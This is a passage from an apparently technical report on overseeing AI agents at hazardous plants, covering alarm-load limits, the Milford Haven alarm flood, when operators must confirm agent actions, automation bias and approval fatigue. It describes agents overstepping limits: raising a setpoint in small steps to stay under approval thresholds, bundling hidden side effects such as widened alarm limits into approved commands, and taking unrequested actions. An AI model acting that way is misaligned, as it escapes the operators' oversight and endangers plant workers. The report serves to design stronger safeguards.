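The current standards support the structure of Bridges's conditions more clearly than his numbers. IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017, and the collection that the International Electrotechnical Commission issued in February still contains that text (IEC, 2026). The main part of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), has separate requirements for treating the control system as a protection layer and for preventing common-cause failures. The standard also requires engineers to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate a safety system, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026).

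The alarm standard, IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is newer. It includes an allowable response time and divides the operator's task into detecting, diagnosing and responding. It also covers refresher training, periodic testing, audits and highly managed alarms. The latest edition of its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, is still ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), though the committee began work on a revision some years ago.

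The half-of-process-safety-time rule has a weaker basis. Bridges introduces it with "usually, we want", which reads like a practitioner's rule of thumb. Much of his material on proving the reliability of human responses was in the 2012 draft of an industry guidebook, but the publishers cut most of it before publication in 2015. HSE, the regulator, sets a looser principle in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, that alarm settings should leave operators enough time for their defined response before the condition escalates.

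Response times vary a lot, which is still a good argument for the rule. Suppose the typical response takes half the process safety time, and about two-thirds of responses take between 0.6 and 1.65 times as long as the typical one. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases, about 1 response in 12 will take longer than the process safety time. That is nearly all of the 1 failure in 10 that the credit allows, before counting any wrong diagnoses. If the typical response took two-thirds of the process safety time, about 1 in 5 would be too late.

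### A time budget for the separator

Suppose the drain valve is stuck, as before, but liquid now arrives at a little under half a cubic metre a minute. The vessel has room for 14 cubic metres between the setpoint and the gas outlet, so the process safety time is 30 minutes. The level alarm sounds at about 11 minutes and the trip acts at about 24. Under the rule, the site has to fit the whole response into half the process safety time, which is 15 minutes.

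An agent compares the flow in with the flow out, analyses the mismatch and sends the operator a message.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent detects the mismatch | 2 | 2 |
| The agent analyses it and routes the message | 3 | 5 |
| The operator acknowledges the message | 2 | 7 |
| The operator diagnoses the fault | 5 | 12 |
| The operator acts | 4 | 16 |

The total is 16 minutes, so the design fails by one minute. It would fail by six if the operator needed 10 minutes for the diagnosis, as Bridges assumes for a complex unit.

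The agent is still useful. Without it, the operator would first learn of the problem from the level alarm at 11 minutes and would need another 11 to acknowledge the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, leaving only about two minutes before the trip. The agent brings the response forward by about six minutes, which will often prevent a shutdown, but the site can't claim that the response cuts the accident risk by a factor of 10.

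The easiest improvement is for the agent to send the two flow readings as soon as they disagree and its diagnosis later, so the operator doesn't have to wait for it. If sending the readings takes only a few seconds, the total falls to about 13 minutes. Throttling the wells from the control room instead of opening a bypass by hand could also save a few minutes.

Another option is to change the process. If the site runs the separator with 2 cubic metres less liquid, the process safety time rises to about 34 minutes and the allowance to 17, so the original design passes. Running it 2 cubic metres fuller, as a production agent might recommend, cuts the allowance to about 13 minutes and leaves even the faster design with no margin.

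Designers should be wary of cutting the time allowed for diagnosis. An operator who skips diagnosis may open the bypass on an almost empty vessel because a level sensor has failed. Designers should also plan for slow response times rather than average ones. An agent that usually answers in 40 seconds may take several minutes when it has to retry or when the network is busy, and both are most likely during a large upset.

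With the original inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the process safety time was 14 minutes, so the allowance is 7 minutes. That rules out credit for any response that sends a technician to the vessel. A response from the control room is allowed in principle, but the decision takes 5 minutes, which leaves 2 for everything else. The assumption that the operator fails only 1 time in 10 is therefore optimistic for that vessel. An operator may still save the compressor, but the safety of people nearby should depend on the trip.

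### When the agent causes the upset

A fast response doesn't help if the fault that starts the upset also suppresses the warning. In the rising-pressure example, the calculation gave a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. But an agent might both control the gas outlet and monitor the pressure for the operator. If a faulty reading led it to close the outlet, it would have no reason to warn anyone, because the move would seem correct based on that reading.

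The operator gets no message, so can't respond. Only the relief valve is left, and the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. That is ten times higher than when the operator could respond, even though the operator is just as competent and the valve just as reliable. Bridges denies credit to an operator who caused the upset, and the same reasoning applies to an agent.

The loss is serious even if the agent causes few of the upsets. Suppose it causes 1 in 10 of them, and an independent alarm alerts the operator to the other nine. Those nine contribute 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00009 accidents a year, while the agent's own upsets contribute 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The total is nearly double the original figure, and the agent's upsets account for more than half of it. If the agent's mistakes add to the existing upsets instead of replacing some, the total is slightly higher.

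The remedy is an alarm that doesn't depend on the agent. It should have its own pressure sensor and its own route to the operator, and the agent should not be able to silence it, delay it or lower its priority. HSE describes similar conditions from EEMUA's guidance for safety-related alarms. These alarms should be independent of the process control system unless that system is designated as safety-related, stay in view while active, and have a simple, obvious response that never varies.

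With that alarm in place, the operator's response can again be credited for upsets the agent causes, too. The credit still depends on the operator believing the alarm even when the agent explains it away, and automation bias makes that less likely.

A site also can't get extra credit by putting more functions into one control system. Fialkowski and colleagues discuss a design credited with a factor of 10 for automatic control and another 10 for an alarm that has separate sensors but runs in the same system. They treat a combined factor of 100 as the most anyone might claim, and add that a stricter reading of IEC 61511 would limit the system, including operator responses to its alarms, to about 10. On that reading, an agent running inside the control system adds no credit. It may still prevent upsets, and the site can count that benefit later if its records show that upsets have become rarer.

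### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

So far, the operator has had only one problem to deal with, but on 24 July 1994 two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had to deal with hundreds. A lightning storm that morning disturbed several units. Liquid kept flowing into a process vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel filled, and liquid escaped through the relief system to the flare, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

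HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have acknowledged and thought about each one. The report found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens also gave no proper overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

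The fault was much like the separator's stuck drain valve. It developed over hours, so in principle people had plenty of time to respond. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have exposed the problem, and the investigators recommended that displays include such balances where appropriate. An AI agent could make that comparison continuously, but reporting the result as one more alarm on top of the other 275 would probably not have helped.

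Milford Haven was not unique. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites investigators at the oil company Esso who counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Recommended rates are far lower. Under ISA-18.2, about 6 alarms an hour for each operator's console is very likely to be acceptable and about 12 an hour is the most that is manageable, according to Fialkowski and colleagues. The standard also limits alarm floods, meaning more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, to less than about 1 per cent of the time. The main British guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition. Human Factors 101 summarises its advice as no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. The operators at Milford Haven faced about 25 times that limit for a major upset.

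Fialkowski and colleagues think it may be wrong to take any safety credit for the operator's response to any alarm if a console averages more than 12 alarms an hour or is in flood for more than 5 per cent of the time. The same may apply if nobody measures the alarm rate. They make an exception for alarms with an independent display, such as a warning light outside a room that may contain toxic gas, because a flood on the main screen may not affect them.

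They also think that false alarms reduce the credit, and that the operator's response falls towards zero as the share of false alarms approaches 50 per cent. If that is right, operators may rarely respond to escalations from AI agents. In the earlier example, with triggers that caught 95 per cent of hazards, 21 out of 22 escalations were false.

Fialkowski and colleagues' claim is plausible, but they give no data for it, and one experiment points the other way. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton had people look for target alarms that made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the total, with an alarm every 1, 4 or 8 seconds. The share of targets didn't affect how well people detected them, but the speed of presentation did. A laboratory test can't reproduce the loss of trust that builds up over months of false alarms at a real plant, so Fialkowski and colleagues may still be right about long-term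 use. Both sources support keeping the alarm rate low.

### Whether AI reduces the load

An agent could reduce the operator's load by combining many alarms into one explanation. At Milford Haven, a message that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it would have helped more than most of the 275 alarms. But the load falls only if the system also hides the other alarms, and one of those may be the one the operator needs. Conventional alarm systems already hide some alarms by fixed rules, for example by suppressing a high-level alarm once the alarm for a higher level has sounded. Engineers can test such rules in advance, which they can't do for every summary a language model might write.

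An agent's escalations could also add to the alarm load. Suppose a console starts at the acceptable rate of 6 alarms an hour over a 12-hour shift. In the earlier example, triggers that caught 95 per cent of hazards produced 10 escalations a shift, which would raise the rate to about 7 an hour. Triggers that caught 99 per cent produced 43, which would raise it to nearly 10. Triggers that caught 99.9 per cent produced 136, which would raise it to more than 17, well over the manageable limit.

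In that last case, the agent could cause the site to lose the credit for every ordinary alarm on the same console, including alarms for equipment the agent doesn't monitor. The calculated frequency of a scenario that depended on a credit of 10 would rise tenfold. The agent's extra detections would have to prevent enough accidents to offset that increase.

There is little evidence on whether AI adds to operators' load or reduces it overall. Honeywell announced the results of its pilots without giving the number of alarms per operator before and after. The agents in the simulated reactor tests of November 2026 prevented many plant stops, which would probably mean fewer alarm floods, but the tests had no operators and did not measure workload. The claim that AI reduces the load is therefore based mostly on vendors' expectations, and the claim that it adds to the load mostly on arithmetic like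 the example above.

A site can get better evidence from its own records by counting alarms and escalations together, for each console, before and after it installs an agent. It should count the first 10 minutes after an upset separately, since a low monthly average can hide an alarm flood. It should also keep the operator's area of responsibility the same during the comparison. If an agent halves the alarms from each vessel but the company then gives the operator three times as many vessels, a console that had 6 alarms an hour will have 9.

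## When a person must confirm an action, and whether the check works

Unlike an alarm, a request for confirmation usually gives the operator no warning that something is wrong, because the plant may be running normally and most of the agent's proposals are fine. Confirmation protects people only if the site requires it for the right actions and the approver can recognise a bad one. Choosing the actions mostly takes careful thought, but the evidence on whether approvers can recognise bad ones is discouraging.

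### Actions that need approval

Five kinds of action deserve a person's approval at almost any hazardous site.

| Action | Example on the separator | What the approver has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or weakening a safeguard | Switching off the level trip for a test | What protects people meanwhile, and when the bypass ends |
| Leaving approved operating limits | Running the vessel fuller than the hazard analysis assumed | Which accidents become faster or more likely |
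| Restarting after a trip | Reopening the inlet | Why the trip acted, and whether anyone is working on the equipment |
| Changing control logic | Rewriting how the controller moves the drain valve | How the new logic behaves in an upset |
| Taking a step that is hard to reverse | Opening the bypass into lower-pressure equipment | What happens if the diagnosis is wrong |

Operator approval is too weak a protection for some bypasses. If an agent can switch off the safety instrumented system once an operator clicks to approve, one careless click removes a safeguard that was supposed to work when people fail. Giving the agent no access to that system is better.

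If an operating limit applies to each change separately, an agent can make a large change in small steps without approval. Suppose the site requires approval for any setpoint change of more than half a cubic metre. An agent that raises the level by 0.2 cubic metres every hour never needs approval, yet after 25 hours it has used all 5 cubic metres between the approved setpoint and the alarm. The limit should apply to the total distance from the approved setpoint.

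A person must confirm restarts because the cause of the trip may still be present, and because levels, flows and temperatures all change at once during a start-up. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower while starting up a unit, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. Changes to control logic need confirmation because an error may have no effect until the next upset, months after the approver has forgotten the change, whereas a wrong setpoint affects the separator the same day.

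A workable test for steps that are hard to reverse is whether the operator could undo the step before it hurt anyone. Throttling the wells passes this test, but venting a vessel doesn't because the operator can't recover the gas.

Engineers can enforce confirmation in software. Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski built a laboratory system in which a cryptographic gate blocks every physical machine action until a person authorises it. A single scripted run of a maintenance task took 14.9 seconds. The software used 1.7 of those, so the person spent about 13 seconds on the decision. The gate proves that somebody approved the action, but not that 13 seconds was enough time to check it.

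### Moving towards safety and away from it

Confirmation delays an action, and the delay matters more for some actions than others. According to the asymmetry argument, an agent should need approval to move the plant away from a safe state, but not to move it towards one. For example, if a separator is filling, the agent should throttle the wells at once and tell the operator, but it should ask before opening them up again.

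This is because throttling the wells requires much less certainty than reopening them. In the earlier example, an unaddressed rise in level carried an expected loss of $100,000, even with the trip working. Suppose throttling costs $5,000 in lost production. It is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds 5 per cent, while reopening the wells is worthwhile only when someone is more than 95 per cent sure that the fault has gone. An agent's uncertain diagnosis can therefore justify throttling the wells but not reopening them.

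*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, makes a similar argument about shutdowns. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Bainbridge also argued that if a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic whatever the cost, and that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

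Protective steps also do harm. Throttling the wells disturbs the units downstream, and a full stop leads to a restart, which is on the list of dangerous actions. An agent that stopped the plant whenever it saw a 5 per cent chance of trouble would cause many restarts. The site can limit the harm by allowing the agent one or two protective steps a shift before an operator must review the cause, and by ensuring that the automatic trip still works whatever the agent has done.

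### When there is no simple safe state

A more basic problem is that the argument depends on everyone knowing which direction is safe, which is fairly clear for the separator but less clear for a fan in a coal mine.

An agent should never stop a mine's main fan without approval, because the fan carries methane out. Suppose the coal releases 2 cubic metres of methane a minute into workings that hold 2,000 cubic metres of air, and the air already contains 0.5 per cent methane. If the fan stops and the methane mixes evenly, the concentration rises by about 0.1 percentage points a minute. It reaches 1 per cent after 5 minutes and 5 per cent, roughly the lowest concentration at which methane explodes, after 45 minutes. In practice methane collects near the roof, so it reaches these concentrations sooner there.

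But suppose a fire starts near the shaft where fresh air enters. The fan then drives smoke towards the miners. Stopping or reversing it might save them, or might let methane build up and reach the fire, so neither "on" nor "off" is a safe state. Restarting a stopped fan is also risky, because it can push accumulated methane past live electrical equipment.

Some steps are still clearly protective. When a main fan stops with people underground, US rules require the mine to cut power to equipment in the working sections and withdraw the miners from them. If ventilation isn't back within 15 minutes, everyone has to leave the mine. An agent could reasonably cut power to the coal-cutting machines and sound the evacuation alarm on its own but leave the decision about the fan to a person.

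The same problem arises on a larger scale in electricity grids. Shedding load means disconnecting some customers so that demand doesn't exceed what the grid can supply or carry. This protects the grid but endangers a patient on a ventilator at home, or a chemical plant that loses its cooling pumps.

Waiting to act can do more harm than acting. During the blackout of August 2003, which left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, the power lines around Cleveland failed one after another for about an hour before the collapse spread. The official investigation concluded that disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. Nobody did so, and the blackout eventually interrupted more than 60,000 megawatts.

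When a large power station fails suddenly, the grid's frequency can drop too fast for anyone to approve a response, so relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers. Engineers made that decision years earlier, when they chose the blocks and their order and left out hospitals where they could. In slower emergencies, an agent could similarly disconnect customers immediately from a list that people had approved, but ask before disconnecting any others.

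So the asymmetry argument holds in a narrower form. An agent may act alone if the hazard analysis shows that the step reduces one hazard without increasing another. If the step would reduce one hazard but increase another, a person must decide whether to take it, and must do so in advance if there won't be time during the emergency.

### Pilots who had to give consent

People generally like being asked for consent, though they may still decide badly when asked. Airline pilots preferred consent in the survey described earlier, and drone operators felt similarly in *Teammates Instead of Tools*. In that experiment, people who identified targets with automated help had less stress and a lower workload when the system needed their consent than when it only advised them. Stress rose slightly when they had only a veto.

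Olson and Sarter tested this with their 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent instructions, called clearances, which the aircraft's automation offered to carry out. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries it out in an unwanted way.

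The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. The finding about low trust is odd, and it suggests that teaching operators to distrust the machine may not solve the problem.

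The likely explanation is that pilots check for what they expect to see. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of a pilot who enters a new runway into the flight computer. On some aircraft, this also deletes the altitude limits for the approach. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed but doesn't look for the deletion. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still failed to notice it among the other numbers.

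Missing an error also slowed recovery. In a 1999 simulator study, according to Olson, pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice when a clearance to descend gave a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them started troubleshooting the autopilot, although it was working correctly.

The same problem could easily arise with an industrial agent. Suppose it proposes halving the flow from the wells, and the same command also widens the low-flow alarm limits so the lower flow doesn't trigger them. The operator checks the flow and approves without noticing the alarm change. A request for confirmation should therefore list everything the command will change, with side effects first.

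The experiment tested only thirty pilots, and its automation is now a generation old. Every flight also included a conflict, which is far more often than real pilots meet one. This probably makes the results optimistic, since people are usually better at finding errors that occur often.

### Wrong advice in medicine and other fields

Controlled experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice in a process-control task seem to be rare, so the evidence on automation bias has to come mainly from other settings. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes six experiments in which people responded to an automated system's proposals, and at least five of them used tasks involving unmanned vehicles or air traffic.

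The most alarming figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, though very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent.

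People do better in some other tasks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose a manoeuvre with the help of a decision aid. They were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong, but they still did so 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent when it was right.

Such results may well exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found the bias with experiments that didn't. Many of those that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public,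 which suggests that training in decision-making gives partial protection.

Plant operators are experts doing their own work, so they may well do better than online volunteers. But radiologists reading mammograms are experts too. A site that relies on its operators' expertise should test whether they catch bad proposals, rather than assume they do because of their years of service.

### Control-room simulators

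A few recent experiments come closer to real plant work. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with alarms in several scenarios at a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each group had a different kind of support, and the fourth had AI advice on what to do. The advice tool's developers found that it could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that people's awareness of the plant's state could decline as they came to depend on it.

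This is the right kind of experiment, but it mainly shows how well people work with useful advice. Catching bad advice is a different skill, and it depends on the awareness that seemed to decline in the experiment. Each scenario lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people behave after a year of good advice.

In *AutoGraph* (2025), six graduate students worked through procedures on a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They used a two-step verification card, which nuclear plants use to make people check their own steps, and omitted no steps. The result is encouraging, but six people are too few to prove much.

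### How users of software agents approve actions

Software developers now approve agents' actions all day, so their work provides far more data on human confirmation than any control room does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default at the time, the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

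Anthropic published the test to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so a low figure helped its case. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Still, Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that confirmation fatigue is real, while wanting independent verification of other claims in the announcement.

Anthropic also found that ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that many click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if 1 request in 200 is unsafe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the same agent proposes, although they may reject a plan just because they would have done the job differently.

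According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be sensible for software, but it means that actions go ahead unless someone stops them, rather than waiting for confirmation.

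*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what approvers miss. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, despite feeling confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw the evidence and misread it. The same problem applies to an engineer who approves an agent's change to control logic, because a successful trial run in normal operation shows almost nothing about whether the new logic will fail in an upset.

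Some of this doesn't apply to plants. A programmer can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its general service to be irreversible, and nearly half of the activity there was software work. Interrupting a programming agent also stops the work, but in a plant liquid keeps flowing into the separator after an operator interrupts the agent. However, operators have training, procedures and their own safety at stake, and they may get 40 requests in a 12-hour shift where a programmer gets hundreds.

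The percentages therefore don't belong in a plant's safety calculation. But the pilots and the programmers, doing very different work 25 years apart, both checked that the automation had done what they asked and missed what else it had done. Control-room operators are probably prone to the same mistake.

### Eighty proposals a day

Suppose an agent proposes 80 actions a day and 1 in 200 is unsafe. That is one unsafe proposal every two and a half days on average. The table shows how often one gets past the human check.

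| Unsafe proposals caught | Unsafe approvals per day | One gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04 | 25 days |
| 50% | 0.20 | 5 days |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 0.35 | 2.9 days |
| None | 0.40 | 2.5 days |

A reviewer at the testers' level is hardly better than no reviewer. Even one who catches 90 per cent of unsafe proposals misses more than a dozen a year, so other safeguards have to stop nearly all of these from hurting anyone. If those safeguards stop 99 out of 100, the site has an accident about every seven years with the 90 per cent reviewer and about every 16 months with the 50 per cent one.

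Reviewers also reject safe proposals. If they reject 3 per cent of the safe ones and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, only about 1 rejection in 8 stops an unsafe one. The other seven look like lost production to a manager, who may then press the operators to reject fewer.

Better agents may not solve the problem, because reviewers who almost never see a bad proposal tend to stop looking. Suppose a new model makes only 1 unsafe proposal in 2,000. If the reviewer still catches 90 per cent of these, one gets through every 250 days. If the catch rate falls to 10 per cent, one gets through every 28 days, hardly better than the 25 days with the old model.

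The drop to 10 per cent is an assumption, but research supports a drop. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, doctors also become less able to detect the remaining errors when the software that checks their prescriptions is more accurate.

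### Why supervisors lose the skill they need

Bainbridge made a more general version of this argument over 40 years ago. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Supervising well requires skill, and people keep a skill only by using it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setpoint with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots it in both directions. After watching the automation for long enough, the experienced operator loses this skill, but still has to take over when something unusual is happening.

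Knowledge of the plant's current state fades as well. Operators who controlled processes by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An approver with two minutes to answer a request has no time for that. People can't solve this by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

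Bainbridge also thought the task was impossible in some cases. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, a person can't check in real time that it has decided correctly. They can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. Some operators evidently disliked the arrangement, since at one automated plant they went back to manual control at night unless a manager was there.

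Part of this argument is weaker for confirmation than for general supervision. An operator doesn't have to redo the agent's optimisation to know that a technician is inside the conveyor, that the gauge was unreliable last week, or that maintenance has removed the relief valve. The agent's data may not include these facts. A person adds most to a confirmation by contributing information the agent lacks, so a site should ask approvers questions like "Is anyone working on this line?" rather than "Do you agree with this setpoint?"

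The argument about fading skill is much harder to answer. The first generation of supervisors learned by controlling the process themselves, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would lack that experience. An operator who has always worked with an agent may never have diagnosed a stuck valve alone.

### Fewer and harder confirmations

The most popular remedy is to ask for confirmation less often, so that the operator can spend more time on each request. In the example, suppose simple software rules let 72 harmless proposals a day go ahead without review. The other 8 include all the unsafe ones, and the operator can spend ten times as long on each. If that raises the catch rate from 50 per cent to 90, an unsafe proposal gets through every 25 days instead of every 5. But if the rules wrongly approve 1 in 10 unsafe proposals, one gets through about every 13 days, and more than half of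 those that get through were never reviewed.

The rate in Anthropic's test fell from 17 per cent to 5 as requests accumulated, which supports the idea, though the testers may also have been tired or bored by then. Shah (2026) also supports it in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, recommending that reviewers have manageable workloads and see the evidence behind whatever the agent flags. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes approval fatigue partly to developers who judge agents by their speed and accuracy and neglect what the reviewer needs.

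In the best experiment on permission rules set in advance, people who used them blocked less of an agent's overreach than people who reviewed every action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or reject every action. Another set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

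The reason was mostly that people approved bad actions when the agent asked, not that their rules allowed them automatically. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Asking less often evidently doesn't make people more careful by itself. Yan's participants were amateurs handling email and shopping, and 11 requests may still have been too many, but a site shouldn't assume that people will catch more bad actions if they get fewer requests.

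The experiment is also relevant to the list of load-shedding blocks that grid engineers approve in advance. Such a list works only if it settles decisions beforehand, and it settles none if every entry reads "ask the operator".

Making a confirmation harder has to mean asking a more demanding question, not adding clicks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. A screen that accepts an approval with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection is therefore badly designed. Asking for a reason either way would be safer.

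The timing of confirmation matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents through long tasks. Confirming at intermediate points reduced the total time by 13.54 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. In a plant, the natural points for confirmation are those where the process can safely pause.

### An independent reading before the advice

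Another remedy is to make operators form their own view before they see the agent's. For example, an operator might have to enter whether the separator's level is rising, falling or steady, and why, before the screen shows the agent's proposal to throttle the wells. If the operator's answer conflicts with the agent's, both have to check again. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function.

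The reasoning is good, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives some indirect support, since people who verify more tend to follow wrong advice less often. But simply prompting people to verify has had little success, as has training them about automation bias. Some people look at information that shows the advice is wrong and still don't notice the error. Bainbridge observed that operators told to log readings can write down numbers without taking them in. The question should therefore require a judgement about the process, since copying a number from a screen can become as automatic as clicking "approve".

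Independent readings take up the operator's time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Independent readings suit restarts, bypasses and logic changes, which can wait ten minutes, but not an upset.

Showing people more of the agent's reasoning is a common alternative, but the results are poor. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A more transparent version of the manoeuvre aid didn't significantly change how often people followed its bad advice either, though they followed it slightly more often. A display is more likely to help if it makes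 a hidden fault visible. An operator can object to a message such as "This change cuts the time before gas escapes from 14 minutes to 12", and Dissanayake's participants were good at reacting to trouble they could see.

### Planted test cases

Sites can also insert unsafe proposals to see who approves them, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. The software has to prevent an approved test proposal from changing anything in the plant. Anthropic's test met this requirement because it changed only the text on the screen.

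Planting test cases is a practical way for a site to measure its own catch rate instead of guessing it, and few other methods would do this. Suppose a site gives each operator 20 planted cases and requires at least 15 catches. An operator whose true catch rate is 90 per cent would fail about 1 time in 100, and one whose true rate is 50 per cent would pass about 1 time in 50. At one case a week, the test takes about five months.

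The evidence that planting makes people more careful is weaker. In experiments, exposing people to automation failures has done little to reduce automation bias. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A site can reduce that risk by announcing the programme and revealing each test immediately afterwards, so that operators don't blame the agent for errors it didn't make. It should also suspend the tests during upsets.

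### Manual practice

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or providing a simulator if that idea was "laughable". Fifteen minutes in each of 180 shifts a year would come to 45 hours, not far below the 60 hours of alarm practice at the nuclear plant mentioned earlier.

The claim that unused skills fade is well supported, but Bainbridge's remedy is a sensible inference that she did not test. It is even less certain to help with confirmation, because an approver mainly needs to diagnose faults, and holding a level steady by hand for 15 minutes gives little practice at that. It would probably be more useful for operators to diagnose simulated faults with the agent switched off, then faults of the same kind with an agent that is sometimes wrong. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought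 of, so the training has to teach general methods of diagnosis as well as set responses.

Bainbridge wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators. That is awkward for companies that are buying AI agents because they are short of experienced staff.

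## Who is qualified to decide

Escalation and confirmation both depend on a qualified person, defined earlier as someone with the competence, authority and availability to decide the matter. For AI agents it helps to split competence in two, because an operator who knows a separator well may know little about how the agent monitoring it can fail. That gives four conditions:

- competence in the hazard;
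- understanding of the agent's limits;
- authority to stop the process or refuse a proposal;
- availability within the time allowed.

All four conditions have to hold at the same time. If each holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only 81 per cent of the time. The site then lacks a qualified person nearly 1 time in 5, which is too often to justify the credit of 10 (no more than 1 failure in 10) that engineers usually give an operator's response. To meet that limit, each condition would have to hold more than 97 per cent of the time, even if the operator never made a mistake.

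### When one condition is missing

Suppose the person on duty is the engineer who installed the separator's agent. She knows its weaknesses, has the authority to approve its actions and is in the control room. The agent reads a high level and proposes opening the bypass around the drain valve. She checks its reasoning, which follows from the reading, and approves. An experienced operator would have known how dangerous the bypass is when the vessel is almost empty, and would have had someone check the gauge first.

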